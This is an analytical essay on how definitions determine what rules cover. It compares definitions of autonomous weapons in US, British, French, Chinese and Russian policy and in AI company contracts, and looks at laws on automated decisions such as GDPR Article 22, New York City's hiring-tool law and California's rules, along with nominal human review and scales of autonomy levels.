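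Almost nothing is known about how many weapons have gone through senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The Congressional Research Service also reported that year that it knew of no weapon that had been through the process. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop (2023) put similar questions to the department for months after the new edition appeared, and in June 2026 its reporters still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming.

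The public count is therefore zero for the first seven years and unavailable after that. The services may have built nothing autonomous outside the exemptions, or they may have kept their designs just inside the semi-autonomous category to avoid the review. An outsider cannot tell which without the internal records of exemptions. If they were avoiding the review, the directive may still have worked, since it would have given engineers a reason to keep a person choosing the targets.

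Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and wants more clarity about who decides when a review is necessary. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither edition makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is. Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the 2023 edition came out, defended the process to reporters, saying that the new working group would gather information for the senior reviewers, who would still make "the call on these systems" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That answers a worry about who is in charge but does little to address the complaint about "appropriate", which lets a reviewer approve a weapon with very little human involvement if the circumstances seem to justify it.

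### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered another revision within 90 days and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline of 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check for a newer edition.

The memorandum does not redefine autonomous weapons. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, and either aim could lead a drafter to change which systems the definition covers. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the secretary of defense with concerns about any rapid change that shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous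 weapons policy* (2026), Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes broadening the definition by treating the software "kill chain", which links sensors and targeting programs to weapons, as a weapon system. A program that picks a target and the missile that hits it would then count as one system that both selects and engages. Whether that system was labeled autonomous would depend on whether a person made a real choice between the two steps.

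### The same words in AI contracts

In early 2026 these definitions became part of a commercial dispute. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

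Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the weapons limit in a public statement in late February. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The company objected to them because it considered current AI models too unreliable for such weapons, but it did not oppose partly autonomous ones.

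The second half of that description follows the directive, but "fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but because a sailor supervises it, one can argue that the human is not entirely out of the loop and that Anthropic's limit would not apply. Both the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and Anthropic's limit would cover a munition that searches for radars with no link to its crew, but neither would cover a missile aimed at a chosen ship.

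OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February and published some of the terms. The department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 for the requirement to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

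The condition about human control in OpenAI's contract is much weaker than it sounds, because it excludes only what the law or department policy already rules out. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment, but it allows senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If they approve such a weapon, it is hard to point to a department policy that requires human control over each target, so the contract's prohibition may not apply. Anthropic's limit would have excluded a class of weapons regardless of department policy.

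OpenAI said that the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not change the contract's limits. But the 2023 text it preserves already permits autonomous weapons after review. The company also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. This is a practical obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected. Sari explains that a weapon system includes the computing equipment and communication links that directly enable the weapon to work, so a model on a distant server that chose targets for a connected launcher could be part of an autonomous weapon system.

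A supplier that disagreed with the department about such a case would have few ways to act on that disagreement. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or block its use, without the government's knowledge and approval.

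## Definitions so demanding that no existing system meets them

Britain, France, China and Russia have each described autonomous weapons in terms meant for machines that do not yet exist. A government that adopts such a description can support a ban, or promise never to build the banned weapon, without giving anything up. The US definition, by contrast, covers guns and munitions that armed forces have used for decades.

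### Britain and the commander's intent

The British definition comes from *JDN 2/11* (2011), a Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses a course of action that will bring about the result its commander wants, without depending on human oversight.

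The ministry wrote that autonomous systems would in effect be self-aware and would understand a situation as well as a human does. Nobody could build such a machine, so no unmanned aircraft in service or in development met the definition. An aircraft that flew its entire mission without human intervention was only "fully automated". The ministry expected manufacturers to one day sell very complex systems as autonomous, but it would still class them as automated if they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. A weapon could therefore carry out every step of an attack by itself and still fall outside the definition.

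The Ministry of Defence's 2017 update of the doctrine, *JDP 0-30.2*, kept the definition and linked it to British policy on autonomous weapons. The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It added that such systems did not exist and might never exist. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that such a statement could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

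*AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee report published in April 2018, examined Britain's definition. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told the committee that the bar was so high as to be effectively meaningless. The committee compared the British wording with definitions from eight other states and found none as demanding. It warned that without clear terms Britain could drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry, and recommended that the country adopt a definition similar to those of other states within eight months.

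The committee somewhat overstated Britain's isolation. Its list includes an Italian definition limited to weapons that adapt "independently of any pre-programming" and are "entirely beyond human control", which no weapon of the time clearly met. Its witnesses also disagreed about which existing systems were autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales suggested that the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars, was autonomous. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at Chatham House, would not call a system "genuinely autonomous" if people had specified which features it should look for.

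The UK Government replied in June 2018 that it had no plans to change the definition, but it later moved away from it. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers adopted NATO's general terms for automated and autonomous systems and said that the defence ministry had no operative definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine.

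In December 2023, a second Lords committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it needs no operator to identify, select and attack targets with lethal force. Weapons with some decision-making autonomy in critical functions would be "partially" autonomous. The Harpy would be fully autonomous under this wording.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers rejected both definitions. They argued that people tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, and that such a ban would threaten British defence while adversaries ignored it. They also objected that the committee's wording depended on what a system could do, so it might cover a system that its users never allowed to act autonomously. The first reason implies that a realistic definition could disadvantage Britain, which the 2011 definition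 never did.

Britain now rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", under a 2022 policy summarised in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government used almost the same phrase to explain what "fully autonomous" means, and repeated that it has no such weapons. But the government itself decides what involvement is appropriate in each context. It has said that a high-speed air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city, so it would presumably accept a supervised Phalanx gun, and might accept a Harpy over empty desert. Lord Clement-Jones complained in April 2024 that the lack of a definition lets Britain assert that it has no fully autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems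 Committee Report Debate* (2024).

The defence ministry can also define autonomous systems broadly. In February 2026 it asked industry for evidence on regulating them, and defined them as systems that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). That wording could cover the Phalanx, the Harpy and many homing missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) says the aim is to make regulation as permissive and simple as possible. A broad definition has little downside for the ministry here, because it only brings more systems into a review meant to remove barriers.

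### France: no supervision at all

France told the CCW in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist". It described them as future systems with no human supervision at all and no communication or control link to the military chain of command. Such a weapon would move through its environment, adapt to it, and choose and fire at targets without any human validation. France thought it would most likely teach itself, because nobody could program a response to every situation in a war, and that it could then select targets independently of its programmers' criteria.

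In April 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own operating rules and act without any human assessment of the situation, from partially autonomous ones, to which commanders assign tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within set limits. The committee advised France to renounce the first kind and allow the second under conditions. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed a similar division for international rules. This division reduces the problem of a high threshold for full autonomy, because a weapon that falls below the threshold is still subject to regulation.

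### China: five characteristics at once

In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. Lethality: it carries a payload able to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
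5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

Much of the definition's narrowness comes from the fourth characteristic, that the weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The law of armed conflict already forbids such weapons, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would mostly repeat existing law. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops.

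Taddeo and Blanchard also reproduce a 2011 Chinese army definition, which describes a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. An advanced anti-ship missile could meet that definition but would have none of the last three characteristics on the diplomats' list.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons, and proposed prohibiting weapons that have all five. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

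A Harpy with no data link fits neither category. It is not "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and does not learn, and it is not "acceptable", because its crew cannot suspend it after launch. A treaty that used these definitions would neither prohibit nor clearly regulate the Harpy, even though it is one of the oldest examples of the kind of weapon under discussion.

### Russia: existing weapons do not count

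In a paper for the same talks, Russia (2018) proposed that existing military systems should not be classed as lethal autonomous weapons, however automated they are. It opposed any discussion of drones under this heading. It also rejected a definition based on identifying and attacking targets, arguing that it would include weapons already in service. Russia wanted the group to discuss only what future weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence might be like.

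Russia also questioned whether future weapons should be restricted in advance. In a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, it called them a complex and wide class that humankind understands only approximately, and did not see this as an argument for preventive restrictions. Together, these positions leave nothing for a rule to control, because they exempt existing weapons on the grounds that they work and future weapons on the grounds that nobody understands them well enough. Consistent with these positions, Russia blocked a text on binding rules in November 2026.

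The Russian defence ministry's working definition described an autonomous weapon system as unmanned equipment that "is not a munition" and performs military or support tasks autonomously, by remote control, or both. This could include a robot vehicle that a soldier steers by radio, but it excludes the Harpy, which is a munition.

### What bans in these words would have covered

The table shows how each description applies to three of the test systems as they were at the time. Targeting decision-support software would meet none of the descriptions, if only because it does not fire weapons.

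| Description | Phalanx gun | Homing missile | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | no: follows set rules | no: follows set rules | no: follows set rules |
| France, 2016 | no: a crew supervises it | no: an operator chose the target | arguable: no link after launch, but people set the type of target |
| China, 2018 | no: a crew can stop it | no: not indiscriminate, does not learn | no: not indiscriminate, does not learn |
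| Russia, 2018 | no: already in service | no: already in service | no: already in service |

The Harpy comes close to meeting the French definition, because nobody supervises it while it searches. France must have read the definition more narrowly, since the Harpy was more than twenty years old when France told delegates that no such weapon existed.

The landmine comes closest to meeting the Chinese definition and falls outside it only because it does not learn. It can kill, nobody controls it once it is buried, nobody can deactivate it remotely, and it explodes under anyone who steps on it.

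### The case for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold want to spare useful weapons. Russia argued that automation can protect civilians, as when an army replaces unguided bombs with guided ones against the same target. Navies will also not accept a treaty that takes away the guns defending their ships. But a drafter can protect such guns without raising the threshold. The US directive counts one of them, the Phalanx, as autonomous but exempts it from senior review, and the ICRC would restrict such guns without banning them. In 2017 Norway suggested counting weapons as autonomous if they search for, identify and attack targets without an operator, but leaving out highly automatic ones that work within tight limits of space and time. Under all three approaches, the rule covers the Harpy or at least arguably does.

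The second reason is that a high threshold isolates what is really new. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the rule is for. A definition based on learning and self-direction works quite well if the danger is a machine that rewrites its own goals and escapes its commander's control. But intelligence is the wrong measure if the rule is meant to prevent the deaths of people nobody chose as targets, because a simple sensor can cause such deaths. Most of the legal worries about verifying a target apply to a radar-hunting munition from the 1990s. Enemark told the second Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the strict British definition seemed to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI.

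States may also find it easier to ban a weapon before anyone depends on it. China cited as a model the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which the parties adopted in 1995, before such lasers were in wide use. But armed forces were already developing them, and the protocol describes a device that engineers could build and inspectors could recognise. States that joined the protocol therefore gave up a weapon they could have had. They would give up much less by banning only weapons that are unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-evolving.

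A high threshold could still become useful if technology reached it and someone could tell that it had. The British definition does not say what an official should look for, so no measurement could settle whether a system meets it. An AI model in 2026 can take a loosely worded goal, work out the steps and carry them out, so one could argue that a drone run by such a model understands higher-level intent. Its manufacturer could answer that the model is only executing a program. China has acknowledged a similar problem with its own list and called for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

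### Twelve official definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that ten states, NATO and the ICRC put forward between 2012 and 2020. They found four recurring characteristics: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose for which people deploy the system. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning, and those of Canada, Israel, Germany and Britain do not specify a purpose.

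Taddeo and Blanchard concluded that such differences make it harder to understand autonomous weapons and to agree on rules for them. They argued that definitions describing future machines draw attention away from the problems of weapons that exist or soon will, and weaken any promise or ban that relies on them. Weapons that fall short of the British threshold have an unclear status or are placed in the more familiar category of "automatic" systems, so people may overlook the questions they raise. They also noted that Britain had accepted NATO's definition without abandoning its older ones, which left it with conflicting tests.

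Their own definition sets a lower bar. An autonomous weapon must pass their general test of autonomy, which even a program with fixed rules can meet. It must also be deployed to exert physical force and be able to "identify, select or attack" a target without intervention. It does not have to be able to change the rules by which it behaves. The definition therefore covers existing weapons, perhaps too many. Because of the word "or", a homing missile that attacks a ship its operator chose could qualify.

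Supporters of demanding definitions make a better case for including the ability to adapt. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one that lawyers and engineers approved, so the original review may no longer be valid. That is a good reason to require a new review whenever a weapon changes its behaviour, but not to exempt weapons that never learn.

### The civilian counterpart

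International technical standards also differ on how much autonomy requires. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary for artificial intelligence, defines a system as autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". ISO 8373, the vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy more loosely, as the ability to "perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention".

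A driverless taxi has autonomy in the ISO 8373 sense because it senses the road and takes passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Under ISO/IEC 22989 it is automated, because it does not leave its approved district or start delivering parcels on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around furniture is also autonomous under the first standard and automated under the second.

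Either definition is acceptable in a vocabulary, which only has to keep terms consistent, but causes problems if a legislator copies it into a scope clause. A law requiring insurance for every "autonomous" vehicle would not cover the taxi under the AI standard's definition, but would under the robotics definition. A law on autonomous machines in general that used the robotics definition would also cover the vacuum cleaner.

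## When adding a human takes a system out of the rule

France's 2016 description of autonomous weapons required a total absence of human supervision, so adding a single supervisor could have taken a weapon outside that description. Some civilian rules on automated decisions have a similar weakness because they cover only decisions that a machine makes alone. A company can try to avoid such a rule by having an employee approve each result. That employee may be a nominal human, someone with no real power, time or knowledge to change the outcome. Civilian rules are a good place to study this problem because many of the companies they cover must publish information that researchers can count.

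### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies this kind of test across whole economies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

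The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an odd incentive to have a human approve automated decisions in advance. A lender that lets a computer refuse loans must offer applicants human review afterward. But if a clerk confirms each refusal before it goes out, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply and that it owes applicants no further review.

The CJEU dealt with a related way of avoiding a rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

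Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, based solely on automated processing, that significantly affects the person. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for its effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers loans because of low scores. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

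The court explained that treating the score as mere preparation would let both companies avoid the rule. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

This reasoning makes the bank clerk's role largely irrelevant, which improves considerably on a literal reading of "solely". But it depends on evidence about what lenders do. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about refusals. The court did not say how strongly a score must influence the lender, so a score that led to refusal in 60 per cent of cases would be hard to classify. The court also tied its concern about circumvention to situations with three parties. A bank that calculates its own scores has the information an applicant would need, so the argument about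 a gap in protection is weaker there.

The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have resisted the change, since a draft of their first compromise text left it out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. That draft could still change during negotiations.

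### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City tried to cover hiring tools that help a human decide as well as those that decide alone. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and first enforced in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Each year, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

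The statute covers any process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes it. "Substantially assist" sounds broad, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to decide what it meant. One comment in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a record of the public consultation, asked the department to narrow the law by deleting "data analytics" and "statistical modelling".

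Under the department's final rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things with its score, ranking or other simplified output:

1. It relies on the output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's judgment.

An employer can get around the weight test by combining its other criteria. Suppose it ranks applicants by a total in which a tool's score counts for 45 per cent, an interview for 30 and references for 25. The tool has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and references into one "human assessment" worth 55 per cent, the tool no longer has the most weight and the law, read literally, doesn't apply, even though every applicant's total is the same.

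Official weights can also hide which part of the process decides the outcome. Suppose the tool gives applicants anything from 1 to 10, while managers give almost everyone a 7 or an 8. With the weights above, the tool's scores can change an applicant's total by about 4 points, while the managers' scores usually change it by about half a point. The tool then largely determines the ranking, even though the managers' assessment officially counts for more.

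### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured how employers responded to the law in its first months. They started with companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added some already known to have published audits and some leading providers of internships, and drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for its audit report and notice as a job seeker would, on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. The researchers also emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, and found two more audits.

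| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents.

The employers in that 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring tools at all, and others may not have heard of the law or may still have been looking for an auditor. Some may send their notices by email, where the students could not see them. Others may use a tool but have decided that it does not "substantially assist" anyone. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it.

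The researchers blame the discretion that the definition gives employers. Two companies can use the same software and have different obligations because they describe its role in their decisions differently. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone would not exempt them.

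Employers do have this discretion, but the counts do not show how many used it to escape the law. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and one employer that replied to the researchers had stopped using them for its New York jobs. Others may have kept unfavourable results to themselves. US regulators often see a warning sign when a hiring process selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market do worse, and some had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A better definition would not have changed what those clients did, because they already knew the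 law applied.

Published audits were still scarce a year after the students' search, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still attributes the law's limited effect to employers' discretion over whether it covers them.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, which was unlikely to work because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination.

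The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in the public audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

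Those figures measure how well the department checked employers, and provide little evidence of how many employers wrongly considered themselves exempt. To find that out, an inspector would have to visit companies that had published nothing and watch how they hire. The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which would be a start. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

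### California narrows its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency chose between a broad and a narrow definition of "automated decisionmaking technology". Its regulations can require a business that uses this technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing or credit to notify people, let them opt out and assess the risks. The agency's draft covered software that uses personal data to carry out a decision, replace a human in making one, or "substantially facilitate" a human's decision. A score that a loan officer relied on heavily could have met the last condition.

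The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* reports that, under the regulation, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

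Suppose a hiring tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager decides whom to interview. The rule may cover the tool under some of the three definitions but not others, depending on what the manager does.

| What the manager does | New York City rules | California draft | California final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the top 20 without opening a file | covered | covered | covered |
| Reads the files and can change the list, but gives the ranking the most weight | covered | probably covered | not covered |
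| Reads the files and gives the ranking no more weight than experience | not covered | arguable | not covered |

California's final rule is harder to avoid with a token human review than a rule that just says "solely", because it describes what the human has to do. But it still doesn't cover a tool that strongly shapes the result, as long as a capable person reviews its output. The National Law Review soon told businesses that with enough human involvement they could use the technology and avoid the compliance work.

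The CPPA narrowed the definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged it not to stifle industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. It also dropped a requirement to assess risks merely because a business profiles people for behavioural advertising. The final rules cost businesses less for at least these two reasons, so a figure for the total saving would overstate the effect of the new definition alone. Some commenters argued that the revised definition was still too broad, but the agency rejected their argument.

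### Testing whether the human matters

To be more than nominal, a human reviewer needs competence, authority and time. California's test explicitly requires the first two but only implies the third, through its requirement to review and analyse. An employee who has to clear 600 applications in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a CV. A drafter could require that reviewers have enough time to examine the evidence behind the output, and that businesses keep records of reviewers' workloads. A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce, but a reviewer could easily fake it by leaving a file open while doing something else.

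Even a competent reviewer with authority and time may defer to the machine. Automation bias can affect a hiring manager, or a programmer approving an AI agent's requests, just as it affects an officer approving a list of targets. A tool that is usually right makes checking feel like wasted effort. The reviewer may also have a personal reason to defer, because someone who overrules the tool and is wrong has to explain why, while someone who followed it can blame the tool.

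Automation bias leads people to accept bad recommendations and to miss problems that the software did not flag. Hiring tools make it especially easy to miss problems, because a manager who reads only the top 20 files will never see an excellent applicant whom the software ranked 300th.

A regulator can detect nominal reviewers more reliably by inserting cases where the tool's answer is known to be wrong than by counting how often reviewers disagree with the tool. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times, and one who approves everything will agree 100 times. A reviewer who never disagrees in a given month may be careless, or the tool may have made no mistakes. But a reviewer who approves 19 out of 20 cases known to be wrong is adding very little.

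Such tests suit a bank that handles thousands of applications better than a shop that hires two people a year. A company can also run them only once the tool is in use, but it has to decide whether the rule applies before then, when it has no record of how its reviewers behave.

### Covering tools that influence the decision

A rule could instead cover any tool that materially influences a decision, whether or not a human was involved, and address the quality of human review through the duties it imposes. The SCHUFA judgment moves partly in this direction because its test is how strongly a lender relies on a score. Wright and colleagues would go further and define hiring tools by their purpose. Their proposal covers any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result or how engineers built the system.

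A purpose test would remove most of the room for argument. An inspector could see from the software itself that it ranks people, and two employers with the same product would have the same obligations. But Wright and colleagues acknowledge a benefit of the present law, which gives employers a reason to rely less on the tool because doing so can take them outside the rule. A purpose test would remove that benefit, since a company that treats the score as a minor hint would pay for the same audit as one that follows it blindly.

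The usual objection to a broad test, and a fair one, is that it covers spreadsheets and calculators. A café owner who types interview marks into a spreadsheet and sorts them has used software to produce a ranking from job seekers' data, but few people think the owner should have to pay for an independent audit. New York's 2017 task force had already faced the same problem with spreadsheet formulas. California's draft raised it again, and Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* discussed spreadsheets when explaining "substantially facilitate" to clients.

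Drafters can exclude ordinary tools by name. California's final definition leaves out web hosting, data storage and other routine technology, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Naming spreadsheets in such a list would be riskier, because a spreadsheet can hold a formula that deducts points for every gap in a person's employment, which could disadvantage mothers as much as a machine-learning model could. An exclusion should therefore depend on what the spreadsheet does. A rule can leave out one that only adds up marks people gave each applicant, but it should cover one that uses a formula to turn facts about applicants into a score.

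That still leaves the rule covering many small employers that use simple formulas, and the better way to spare them is to vary the duties. A simple duty, such as telling applicants that a tool will score them, can apply to everyone. The rule can require an annual audit only for tools that score large numbers of people, where an error does the most harm and there is enough data to measure bias.

A legislature that prefers to keep an exemption for real human review can at least make it visible by having employers that consider themselves exempt file a short statement. The statement would name the tool and the person who reviews its output, and describe that person's power to overrule it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for a similar record when officials conclude that a weapons programme does not need senior review, although that record stays inside the department. In New York, a public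 register of such statements would have let the students distinguish employers that claimed an exemption from those that ignored the law.

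## Using levels instead of a single line

A single threshold, like the one in New York City's hiring law, makes a duty all or nothing. A levels taxonomy is a numbered scale that sorts systems by how people and machines divide a task. It lets a drafter attach light duties to some levels and heavier ones to others. The drafter still has to define each level, though, and a six-level scale has five boundaries to argue about instead of one.

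### Ten levels, and advice to stop using them

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale in a report for the US Navy on controlling undersea robots. Researchers have since proposed similar scales for many other machines, including AI agents. In a shortened form, the ten levels are:

1. The human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
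3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the human.
10. It decides and acts without involving the human at all.

The scale is more detailed than the loop terms. A human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and more or less out of the loop from level 7. A bank clerk who confirms a computer's loan refusals works at level 5. A supervised Phalanx gun is at about level 6.

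A homing missile is harder to place because its functions can be at different levels. If an officer picks the target ship without a computer's help, the choice of target is at level 1. After launch, the missile steers itself and nobody can intervene, so guidance is at level 10. A treaty that banned weapons "at level 8 and above" would ban or permit this missile depending on which function the inspector scored. An average of 5.5 would not accurately describe either function.

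The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, raised this kind of objection in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, published in July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The board reviewed the department's studies of autonomy levels, found that they gave designers little help, and recommended that the department stop using levels. It argued that levels drew attention to the computer, when the important issue was how the computer and its operators worked together. Levels also suggested that a system has one fixed degree of autonomy, although a system performs many functions at once and can divide each one differently between operators and the computer as a mission proceeds. The board wanted designers to record which decisions belong to people and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank of commander.

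This is good advice for engineers, who can record forty such divisions for one aircraft. But a legislator has to tell thousands of companies whether they must file a report, which is easier with a short scale. The most developed short scale is for cars.

### How the driving scale works

SAE International is an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles. It first issued its scale of driving automation, known as J3016, in 2014. The full definitions are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and depend on four terms:

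- The **dynamic driving task** is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing a destination or a route is not part of it.
- **Object and event detection and response** is the part of that task that consists of noticing things, recognising them and reacting, as when a driver sees a child run into the road and brakes.
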